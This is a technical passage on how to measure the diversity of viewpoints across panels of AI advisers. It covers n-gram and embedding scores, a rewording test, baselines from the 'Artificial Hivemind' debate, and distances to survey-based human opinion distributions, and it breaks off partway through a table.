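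Length distorts these scores because longer texts repeat common words and phrases more often. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), Shaib and colleagues scored news articles written by people. Whole articles, which averaged about 452 words, had a compression ratio of 2.62. Their first three sentences had a ratio of 2.37, so the excerpts looked more varied. Scores like distinct-n also depended strongly on length, while self-BLEU depended on it only weakly. To correct for length, the team cut every text to the length of the shortest. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), Guo, Shang and Clavel instead drew a fixed sample of 40,000 n-grams from each model's output.

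The number of answers matters for the same reason. More answers mean more text, which lowers distinct-n, and give each answer more references to match, which raises self-BLEU. It also matters whether the answers respond to one question or many. Guo and colleagues took one output for each of many prompts. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question could do well on this kind of test, so a good result is weak evidence of diversity in a panel answering a single question.

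### Scores that compare embeddings

Embeddings should help with restatements, because texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The simplest embedding score, mean pairwise cosine distance, subtracts each pair's cosine similarity s from 1 and averages over all pairs of n answers:

mean distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ), summed over pairs i < j

Panel Q has seven answers for position A (pay a lot, within a cap) and three for position B (owe future people only a habitable world). Suppose that answers for the same position have identical embeddings and that A and B have similarity 0. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 21 mix A with B, so the mean distance is 21/45 = 0.47. If A and B instead have similarity 0.7, the mean distance falls to 0.14.

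Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, works with groups and their shares:

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j. The result is the expected distance between two answers drawn at random with replacement. For panel Q it is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 when the similarity between A and B is 0, and 0.13 when the similarity is 0.7. If each answer counts as its own group, Rao's entropy is the mean pairwise distance multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so for ten answers either score can be calculated from the other.

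Both can fall when a panel gains a viewpoint. A panel split evenly between two positions at distance 1 has a Rao's entropy of 0.5. If the panel instead splits equally among those two positions and a compromise at distance 0.5 from each, Rao's entropy drops to 0.44, because many pairs now include the compromise and are closer together. Measures based on average distance give polarised panels higher scores, so they may not suit a user who wants to hear every reasonable position.

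The Vendi score avoids this problem. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed it as an effective number that takes similarity into account. It starts from a square table of the similarities between all n answers, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The next step is to find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Each eigenvalue gives the weight of one independent pattern in the table. They add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares in the effective-number formula:

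Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When there are two positions with shares p and 1 − p, and answers for the same position are identical, the only eigenvalues above zero are

λ = ½ [1 ± √(1 − 4p(1 − p)(1 − s²))]

For panel Q with s = 0, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3, the same as the shares, and the score is 1.84. With s = 0.7, they become 0.878 and 0.122, and the score drops to 1.45. The panel has the same viewpoints in the same proportions both times, and only the embedding model's rating of how alike A and B sound has changed. In the compromise example, by contrast, the Vendi score rises from 2 to 2.49 when the third position is added.

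Pasarkar and Dieng later added an adjustable order, q, in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023). A low order gives more weight to rare items, and at infinite order the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue. With s = 0, panel Q scores 1.92 at order 0.5, 1.84 at the usual order of 1, and 1.43 at infinity. Vendi scores from two reports are comparable only if both used the same order and embedding model.

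Effective rank applies the same formula to the singular values of the embeddings, which measure how far the answers extend along each independent direction. If the embeddings all have length 1, the squares of the singular values are proportional to the Vendi eigenvalues. Effective rank uses the unsquared values, so it gives small variations much more weight than the Vendi score does.

| Score for panel Q | Similarity of A and B is 0 | Similarity of A and B is 0.7 |
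|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Vendi score | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| Effective rank | 1.96 | 1.79 |

In practice, answers that defend the same position never have identical embeddings, so the Vendi score and effective rank depend on sample size. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.85, ten answers have a Vendi score of 2.00 and twenty have 2.29, even if they all defend the same position. Mean pairwise distance is 0.15 in both cases.

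### Tevet and Berant's test of diversity metrics

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, devised a test for diversity metrics. They produced sets of texts whose diversity they controlled, then checked whether each metric's score rose and fell with it.

In a preliminary test, Tevet and Berant varied a language model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 and collected ten outputs per set. On three writing tasks, the rank correlation with temperature was 0.76 to 0.91 for distinct-n and 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings of diversity. They took this as a hint that temperature mostly changes a text's wording.

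The main test compared sets of responses that varied in both wording and content with sets that varied only in wording. For each prompt, a crowdworker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The same worker then chose one response and rephrased it five times, keeping the content the same. One prompt was "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" A set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really". A set with a single message included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

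Workers produced 100 sets of each type for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. Tevet and Berant then measured how accurately each metric could tell the two types apart using its best single cut-off. Guessing would be right half the time. The table also gives the rank correlation between each score and the type of set.

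| Metric | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% (0.57) | 67% (0.34) | 68% (0.33) |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings, mean pairwise similarity | 90% (0.77) | 79% (0.59) | 81% (0.68) |
| Human ratings | 95% (0.85) | 81% (0.63) | 89% (0.78) |

Embedding-based metrics clearly beat n-gram metrics and came close to human ratings on replies. Distinct-n did better than chance, presumably because workers who rephrased one response five times tended to reuse some of its words. To remove that clue, the researchers built a collection of 3,000 sets in which distinct-n did not correlate with content. On replies from this collection, human ratings correlated with the type of set at 0.7, and the best automatic metric did so at 0.6.

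Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. When Tevet and Berant asked raters to judge only the form of the replies, their scores still separated the two types of content 79% of the time, so the raters had trouble judging form separately from content. In pilot studies, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality, and they struggled to rate sets of more than ten responses. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that poor quality also lowered diversity ratings in its own human evaluation. In that evaluation, a reward model trained to score diversity came closer than cosine distance to the human ranking of the story-writing methods.

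The test was also fairly easy. It compared five different replies with five rephrasings of one reply, which is like comparing a panel that has five viewpoints with panel P, whose ten differently worded answers all defend position A. A buyer choosing between two panels will usually face a smaller difference.

### Smaller differences

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at smaller differences using mathematics, where two correct solutions may follow the same approach or different ones. Annotators compared 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80% of them. Light rewordings, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, then made solutions with the same approach score as further apart than solutions with different approaches, by both n-gram and embedding distance.

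Shared material caused the opposite error. Correct solutions to a problem repeat the same conditions and setup, and their median word overlap was 61.2%. The metrics were worse at detecting a real difference in approach when the overlap was high. AI advisers also tend to restate the question and add similar caveats, so an analyst could reasonably remove that material before computing distances.

Existing metrics could usually distinguish sets with one approach from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three, or three from four. A high embedding score may therefore be fair evidence that a panel doesn't just repeat itself, but a slightly higher score than another panel's is weak evidence of an extra viewpoint. Yao found something similar with opinions. For most models, giving personas a full biography slightly raised the mean pairwise distance between their answers.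 But human raters in a blinded comparison noticed no gain in the breadth of viewpoints, perhaps because they were told not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint.

### Paraphrases and nonsense

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked whether poor text can produce misleading diversity scores. In their main task, a model gets a few words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and writes plausible sentences that use all of them. Three models each wrote sets of four sentences. The researchers made some sets less varied by replacing sentences with paraphrases of others in the set. They also made poor sets by asking for nonsense or by shuffling the nouns or all the words.

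GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and the researchers counted how often each of 12 metrics picked the same set of a pair as more varied. To check GPT-4o, they gave 70 pairs to five trained annotators, who agreed with it 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another. These are the results for sentences by GPT-4 Turbo:

| Metric | All pairs | Good sentences | Poor sentences |
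|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 48.4% | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 76.9% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi score with embeddings | 79.3% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Chamfer distance | 80.6% | 80.2% | 80.8% |

Self-BLEU performed fairly well on good sentences but far worse than chance on poor ones. Shuffling every word breaks up the repeated phrases that Self-BLEU measures, so scrambled text scored as highly diverse. Shuffling barely changed the embedding scores, but they were wrongly high for sentences that were grammatical but made no sense. The average Vendi score was 2.01 for ordinary sets and 2.63 for nonsense sets.

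Chamfer distance, the most accurate metric in the table, is the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, so it can be low for a set of different ideas if every item has a close paraphrase. It averaged 3.09 on the researchers' scale for two sentences with one paraphrase of each, but 9.54 for three versions of one sentence and a single version of another, although both sets contain two ideas. This weakness matters for panels because one in which two advisers defended each of five positions could score as low as panel P, where everyone defends A.

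### Number, balance and distance

"More diverse" can mean several things. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate three components of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Variety is the number of groups, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how far apart the groups are. Panel Q has more variety than P. Q would gain balance if its seven-to-three split became five to five. It would gain disparity if its B answers were replaced by E (let the affected communities decide), assuming that E is further from A than B is.

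The team collected 21 embedding-based measures and grouped them by how they work. Some average distances, some measure the space that the items occupy, some compute an entropy, and some build a network of links between items. For each component, the researchers then built a series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only that component increased, and checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. They built one version of the datasets from artificial points, to avoid using an embedding model, and the other from Wikipedia sentences grouped by article topic.

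Six measures ordered the artificial data almost perfectly on all three components, but none did so on real sentences, where disparity was the hardest component to detect. No measure responded to one component alone, so a rise in any of these scores does not show which component has changed.

| Measure | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | average distance over all pairs | several measures did better on every component |
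| Chamfer distance | average distance to the nearest neighbour | a first choice for variety |
| Minimum spanning tree | length of the shortest network that links all the items | a first choice for variety and for disparity |
| Graph entropy | how evenly each item's distances are spread over the other items | first choice for balance and best overall |
| Vendi score | effective number from the similarity table | second choice overall |
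| Convex hull volume | area that the items cover on a two-dimensional map | worst overall |

Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance, although it is the most common of these measures. Its average correlation with the correct order was roughly half as high for real sentences as for artificial points. Results also changed with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with a second, and strong only on balance with a third. With a model trained to represent writing style, the measures could not detect differences in topic.

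The ranking applies only partly to panels. A panel has perhaps ten answers, not 10,000 sentences. Graph entropy and spanning tree length are both sums over items, so they grow with panel size, and three refusals would lower them even if no viewpoint had disappeared. The Vendi score is easier to interpret at this size. More importantly, the groups in the benchmark are topics, such as anthropology and materials science, whereas the answers in a panel are all about the same topic and differ in what they say about it. The benchmark did not test whether any measure can detect such differences.

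### Opposite views in similar words

Other research suggests that embeddings are poor at distinguishing changes in wording from changes in meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, so "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get similar vectors. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence saying that funding for some grants "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98.

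Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, measured how often this causes mistakes. They gave three embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. Of the results from the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% were arguments on the right topic but the wrong side. Extra training on opposed arguments cut that to 2%, but on another dataset the same training raised the share of arguments on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. Training can teach an embedding model to distinguish stance, but an analyst shouldn't assume that an ordinary model does.

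In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found that reversing a statement always moved its embedding less than fully restating it did, across several small test collections and every model configuration. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. When Frias compared reversals and restatements that kept the same proportion of the original words, the reversals usually moved the embedding more. The embeddings therefore carried information about meaning, but differences in wording had a larger effect. The collections came from a single project, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

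### The rewording test

These findings suggest a test that users can run on any diversity score before relying on it. A score that measures viewpoints should barely change when an answer is reworded, but it should change when the answer expresses a different view in similar words.

1. Take one answer and reword it until there are ten versions with the same stance and the same main reason. Someone other than the writer should check that neither has changed.
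2. Keep five of the versions. For each, write a copy that changes the stance with as few edits as possible. The five versions and their edited copies make a second set of ten.
3. Score both sets with the same metric and embedding model, keeping the answers about equally long.

The first set has one viewpoint, so a good measure should score it close to the minimum, which is 0 for a distance and 1 for an effective number. The second set has two viewpoints and should score clearly higher.

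Panel P can serve as the first set, provided all its members give the same reason for a cap. Suppose any two of its answers have a similarity of 0.85. To make the second set, the analyst keeps five answers and edits a copy of each, changing "accept heavy costs, provided there is a limit" to "accept heavy costs, whether or not there is a limit". Suppose each copy has a similarity of 0.96 to its original and 0.85 to every other answer.

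| Score | Panel P: ten answers for a cap | Edited set: five for a cap, five without one |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.150 | 0.138 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.135 | 0.124 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| Effective rank | 6.56 | 5.78 |
| Effective number, after sorting by position | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With these similarities, every embedding score fails both parts of the test. The Vendi score counts two viewpoints in P and effective rank counts more than six, and all four scores fall when half the panel changes its viewpoint. Distinct-n would probably fail too, since the edited copies repeat most of the words in their originals. Only the count made after sorting moves in the right direction, and only if whoever does the sorting notices the edit.

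Differences in wording can also give P a higher score than a panel with more varied views. If the answers in Q were phrased more uniformly, with a similarity of 0.95 within each position and 0.7 between A and B, Q's Vendi score would be 1.80, below P's 2.00.

A metric that fails the test can still describe how repetitive a panel is to read, but it can't support a claim about viewpoints, and a low score doesn't show that the advisers agree. If a metric passes only the second half of the test, the reworded set's score shows how much wording alone contributes. A panel's score is evidence of a second viewpoint only if it is higher than that.

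Analysts can test a language-model judge the same way. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort solutions by approach, and it matched the human labels on 85% of pairs. On the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, it was wrong only twice. A judge may therefore pass this test even though distances fail it, but mathematical approaches could be easier to tell apart than moral reasons.

Passing the test is less reassuring if a developer has trained a model to raise the same score. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with a reward for textual variety. Sets of 16 correct solutions from this model contained 1.52 different approaches on average, compared with 1.79 after ordinary training and 2.30 before any training. Most of the gain in textual variety came from new ways of writing up the same approach. Rewarding the model for variety as judged by a second language model didn't help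 either. By that model's count, the number of approaches fell 18% during training, but by the count of GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, it fell 38%. A user assessing a panel tuned for diversity should therefore score it with a measure that its developer did not use.

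## Setting a baseline for similarity between advisers

Suppose ten advisers answer the question about people centuries away, and their answers have an average cosine similarity of 0.78. The score could be this high even if the advisers disagreed, because sharing a language, a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary makes any two answers more similar. To interpret 0.78, an analyst needs a baseline, which is the score to expect if the effect under test were absent. In a recent dispute over whether AI models all give much the same answers, the conclusion depended largely on the choice of baseline.

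### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,000 open-ended queries from the WildChat conversations. More than 70 models each answered 100 of these queries 50 times, and the researchers compared the embeddings of the answers. When one model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of answers to different queries scored 0.1 to 0.2.

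The best-known example came from the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". The researchers plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and reported a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also found that the 50 most similar answers to each query came from about eight different models on average. If each model had kept to its own kind of answer, all 50 would have come from one model.

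The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, wrote in its announcement that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique responses. This is a guess, because Jiang and colleagues did not ask people to answer the queries themselves. The 31,250 human judgements they collected were all ratings of answers written by models.

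### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to different queries are too easy a comparison. Such a comparison might pair a blurb for an invented religion with an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than those two texts, whether people or models wrote them.

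They proposed comparing answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a metaphor about a thief who steals hours. They found such pairs in two ways, using answers from 43 models that the original team gave them. For 15 prompts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and assigned each answer to one core idea. For 50 prompts, they clustered the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different clusters. The second method is partly circular, because the same embeddings define the clusters and are used to compute the similarity scores, but the two methods' medians were close.

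| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language-model labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters of embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 or 3.1 times the share among pairs with different ideas, depending on how the ideas were identified.

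It is hard to say whether this remainder measures the size of the hivemind effect. The full set of same-prompt pairs includes pairs that share an idea, and the stricter baseline excludes them by design, so any collection in which some ideas recur would show an excess, even one written by people. The ratio is evidence that models repeat ideas, but not that they repeat them more than people would.

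The stricter baseline can also hide framing that the models share. All its "different ideas" came from models, so shared framing raises the baseline along with the panel's measured similarity, and the comparison cancels it out. If the advisers only ever proposed positions A to D, pairs drawn from those four would set the baseline, and a panel spread evenly over them would look as varied as possible even though no adviser had raised E (let the affected communities decide). Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own baseline, which includes any writing style common to all models. They say that only human answers could show how much that matters.

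An analyst also cannot use 0.7 as the baseline for every question. With the language-model labels, the typical similarity between different ideas was 0.33 on one prompt and 0.81 on another. Similarity is only a modest guide to whether a particular pair shares an idea. When one pair shared an idea and another did not, the pair with the shared idea had the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

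### What the answers compared time to

To test the claim about two clusters, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to, for both the original answers and 750 new ones from 15 mostly newer models.

| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
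| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers offered several metaphors, so one answer can count in more than one row. Only a small minority of answers in each set used weaving. One metaphor dominated the models' answers, and many others appeared rarely, including glaciers, candles and calligraphers.

The rarer comparisons add less variety than they seem to, because most of them appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. There were 132 such answers among the 750 new ones, all from five models. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, compared with 6.23 for the whole set. Ten of these single-metaphor answers drawn at random would all be rivers about one time in five. The correction to "two clusters" is sound, but it should not reassure a user who hoped for variety.

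Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated but question whether that is a defect, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and might do so just as often if asked. They also show that time is an extreme case. Across 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time and 72% about change, but only 23% about nature.

### Rewording the prompt

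Similarity stayed high under the special sampling method, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about whether other remedies work, and they tried five new wordings of the prompt on the 12 topics. In the most effective wording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

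| Measure, averaged over 12 topics | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the embeddings | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Commonest idea, as a share of answers the labeller could place | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

Effective rank nearly tripled, but the rise in the number of ideas was too small and uneven across topics to distinguish from chance. The clearest change in content was that the most common idea appeared less often. An analyst with only the embedding scores would have reported a large gain in diversity.

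The poet prompt may still have produced new ideas, because the labeller counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 sampled answers shared it. The share of answers that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to about 40% under the two rewordings tested this way. Those answers could contain many rare ideas or just be hard to classify.

Rewording the prompt made each model's own answers more varied but did not clearly move the models further apart. This less prominent result may matter more for a panel of separate models. When the researchers averaged each model's embeddings, four of the five rewordings slightly lowered Rao's entropy across those averages, though effective rank rose under all five. A reworded prompt may therefore give the user ten advisers who each vary their answers more, but whose typical answers are still close together.

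### The revised paper

Jiang's team posted a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* on 6 October 2026, soon after the reanalysis appeared. The revision calls the comparison with different queries a reference and not a matched baseline. It now describes the two clusters as "two visually prominent regions" of the map, and training as "another crucial component" of a solution. The main figures have not changed, and the abstract still calls the outputs of different models "strikingly similar".

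These changes closely match the three main criticisms, but the revised paper does not cite the reanalysis, and there appears to be no separate published reply. It is therefore unclear whether the reanalysis prompted the changes.

The two teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in their newer models, in line with the original result, and they say explicitly that they have not settled whether the hivemind is real. Nobody has yet shown how varied people's answers to the Infinity-Chat queries would be, or validated a similarity threshold above which two answers count as the same idea. A finding about metaphors may not hold for contested moral questions, where developers often train models to present several sides.

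### Comparing a model with itself

Someone choosing between ten samples from one model and one answer from each of ten models needs a different baseline, which is how much a single model's answers vary. If every model contributes the same number of answers, Rao's entropy for the whole pool is the average entropy within a model plus a part due to differences between models. In the plain-prompt data on metaphors, the pool's entropy is 0.341, with 0.191 from variation within models and 0.150 from differences between them, so differences between models account for about 44% of the variation.

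Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, made this comparison on 279 Infinity-Chat prompts with 18 models. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between two answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models, and 0.895 between random pairs from the whole collection. They combined the three into one score:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

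A score of 1 means that models differ from one another no more than each differs from itself, and 0 means that they are as far apart as random pairs. The score for embeddings was 0.905, which suggests that a second model adds little. But the random pairs are mostly answers to different prompts, so this score depends on the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. If the random-pair distance were 0.3 instead of 0.895, the score would fall to 0.62. The raw distances are easier to interpret. Answers from two different models were 74% further apart than two answers from the same model.

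Qiu and colleagues also found that the trend over time depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models from five families fell by 10.0%, while a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%. In a test with 90 pairs of answers, the sentence-level measure agreed more closely with human judgements of meaning, with a rank correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.42 for whole-answer embeddings. A falling embedding distance is therefore not enough to conclude that models are converging.

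### What each baseline can show

| Baseline | How to build it | What a difference from it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | Pair answers to different questions | The answers address the same question | Whether they take the same position |
| Same prompt, different ideas | Sort the answers by position, then pair across groups | Some positions recur | Shared framing, and whether people repeat themselves less |
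| Same model, repeated | Sample each model several times | A second model adds more than a second sample | Whether what it adds is useful |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the advisers' names to the answers at random, many times | It matters which adviser answered | Whether all the advisers share a view |
| Matched human answers | Put the same question to people under the same conditions | The panel is more or less varied than those people | Whether those people covered the reasonable positions |

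The 50 most similar answers came from eight models. That looked like strong convergence when compared only with the lower anchor of 1, which would mean that each model's answers formed a separate group. Randomly shuffling the model names among all 1,250 answers would put about 22 different names on the 50 most similar, on average. Eight is far below 22, so the answers still cluster by model, although the models overlap somewhat.

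The same test guards against mistaking chance for a real difference between models. Suppose panel Q's ten answers came from two models, five each, and all three answers for position B came from the same model. Randomly shuffling the model names among the answers would put all three B answers with one model a sixth of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence that the models disagree. The test cannot detect a view that the models share. In panel P, every answer supports A, so shuffling the names changes nothing.

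Using two baselines together makes an average similarity much easier to interpret. Suppose an analyst finds that reworded versions of one position on this question have an average similarity of 0.85 and that different positions average 0.71. Both figures are close to the medians in the reanalysis. The analyst can then calculate each example panel's expected score from the number of its 45 pairs that combine different positions.

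| Panel | Pairs with different positions | Average similarity | Place between the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Q | 21 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R | 35 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Ten different positions | 45 | 0.71 | 1 |

The last column is (0.85 − average similarity) / (0.85 − 0.71). Every panel scores above 0.7, even the one in which no two advisers agree, so a threshold of 0.7 would classify them all as too similar. Q, whose advisers split seven to three between two positions, would score 0.78, the same score that looked like near-agreement. Real pairs vary widely around these averages, so the last column gives only a rough estimate. The analyst also has to sort some answers by hand to obtain the baselines.

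### Why clean human answers are hard to collect

To show that AI advisers are less varied than people, we need human answers to the same question. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for the structure of the answers. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of emotions on a six-point scale and found that people's had a higher effective number of categories for every emotion and culture tested. The eight researchers who answered NoveltyBench's prompts also gave more varied answers than most leading models. However, these tasks are very different from answering an open-ended moral question.

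Collecting new human answers has become difficult because people paid to write them online can ask a chatbot instead. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, suspected that models had written most of the submissions, and did not use it as a baseline. Such contamination badly distorts a measure based on pairs. If 60% of the "human" answers come from chatbots, only about 16% of the pairs contain two answers by people. The human sample then resembles the models' answers, and the measured difference between people and models is smaller than the real one.

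Removing answers because they resemble a chatbot's introduces bias, since it will also remove people who happened to choose a common idea or a plain style. The remaining human answers could then look more varied than people really are. Checking where an answer came from is safer than judging how it reads. Researchers could also use text from before chatbots were common, though it will seldom answer the same question at the same length. Even the writing of people who work without help may have changed, since Jiang and colleagues cite studies that found shifts in human writing after ChatGPT spread.

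Instructions can also distort a human baseline. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, argue that paid participants who all follow the same guidelines may agree more than people do in everyday life. They used highlights that readers had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents on Glasp, the authors' platform, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences in the same documents by importance. In a typical document, where each reader or model chose 14 sentences, two readers had 4.1 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7.

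Part of that overlap arises because both readers and models favour sentences in certain places. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each chosen sentence at random with others of similar position and length, and subtracted the overlap that remained. This left 0.6 shared sentences for the readers and 2.8 for the two models. Across all pairs of models, the median excess was 2.3 times the readers' figure. The researchers checked the baseline by confirming that random selections scored almost exactly zero. Two earlier versions of their calculation had been wrong, and one would have made unrelated algorithms appear to agree.

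The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because the researchers had models rank every sentence and kept the top ones, but drew each reader's sentences at random from everything that reader had marked. As a share of the sentences chosen, the excess was 0.203 for the two models and 0.040 for the readers, a gap of 0.163. When the researchers treated the models' choices in the same way as the readers', the gap halved to 0.082. They also had to assume that readers rarely saw one another's highlights. The comparison covers only which sentences the models and readers picked out, not the positions they took on them.

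On a moral question, a small group of people who write their answers under supervision, before seeing any from an AI, may be a better baseline than thousands of anonymous submissions. As with samples from a model, about thirty people chosen at random would usually include someone with a view held by one person in ten, but they would miss a view held by one in a hundred about 74% of the time.

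## Comparing answers with the distribution of human opinion

Polling organisations have already asked thousands of people many contested questions under known conditions. An analyst can use their data instead of collecting new human answers, provided the panel can answer in the same form. The comparison tests how well a panel matches a population, but not whether it covers every reasonable position.

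### From a survey question to a set of shares

The analyst first has to name the population, because a panel whose answers match those of adults in the United States may give very different answers from adults in Russia. Estimates for narrow groups are less certain. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate for people of one age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate for one gender.

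The panel should then get the survey's own wording and answer options, in the same order. These shares exclude refusals, since "I'd rather not say" is not a point on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

An analyst can turn a model's answers into shares for each survey option in several ways. If the options have letters, the analyst can take the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and so on as its next word, then rescale them to add up to 1. This takes little compute, but *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites research showing that the most probable letter often differs from the answer the model writes out. The mismatch is worse in models that follow instructions poorly. The analyst can instead ask the question many times and count the written answers. A third method, included in *Survey Response Generation* (2025), is to let the model answer freely and then use a second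 prompt to assign the answer to one of the options.

If each member of a panel answers many times, the analyst averages the members' shares.

### Three distances

Total variation distance adds up the differences between two sets of shares, p and q, and halves the result:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance is the smallest share of a panel's answers that would have to change for the panel to match the public. Panel R gave 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% of its answers to positions A to E, and the public's shares are 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%. The differences are 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0.10, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.10.

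Jensen-Shannon distance compares both sets with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ))

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. Like total variation, the measure runs from 0 when the two sets of shares are identical to 1 when they do not overlap.

| Distance from the public | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Panel P | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Panel Q | 0.35 | 0.45 |
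| Panel R | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Both distances rank the panels the same way, but Jensen-Shannon distance penalizes omissions more. R's omission of E (let the affected communities decide) accounts for half of its total variation distance and about 92% of the sum under the square root in its Jensen-Shannon distance.

Neither formula accounts for order among the answers. That is right for positions A to E, which have no natural order, but wrong for answers on a scale. For example, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked what priority the federal government should give to education spending to improve life for future generations. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the public's answers: 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done".

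Wasserstein distance measures how far answers would have to move along such a scale. Moving 10% of the answers by two steps costs 0.2, and the distance is the lowest total cost of turning one set of shares into the other. For N evenly spaced options it equals

W = Σ |Fₚ(k) − F_q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below. The next table applies it to four imaginary panels, each unanimous.

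| Every adviser answers | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
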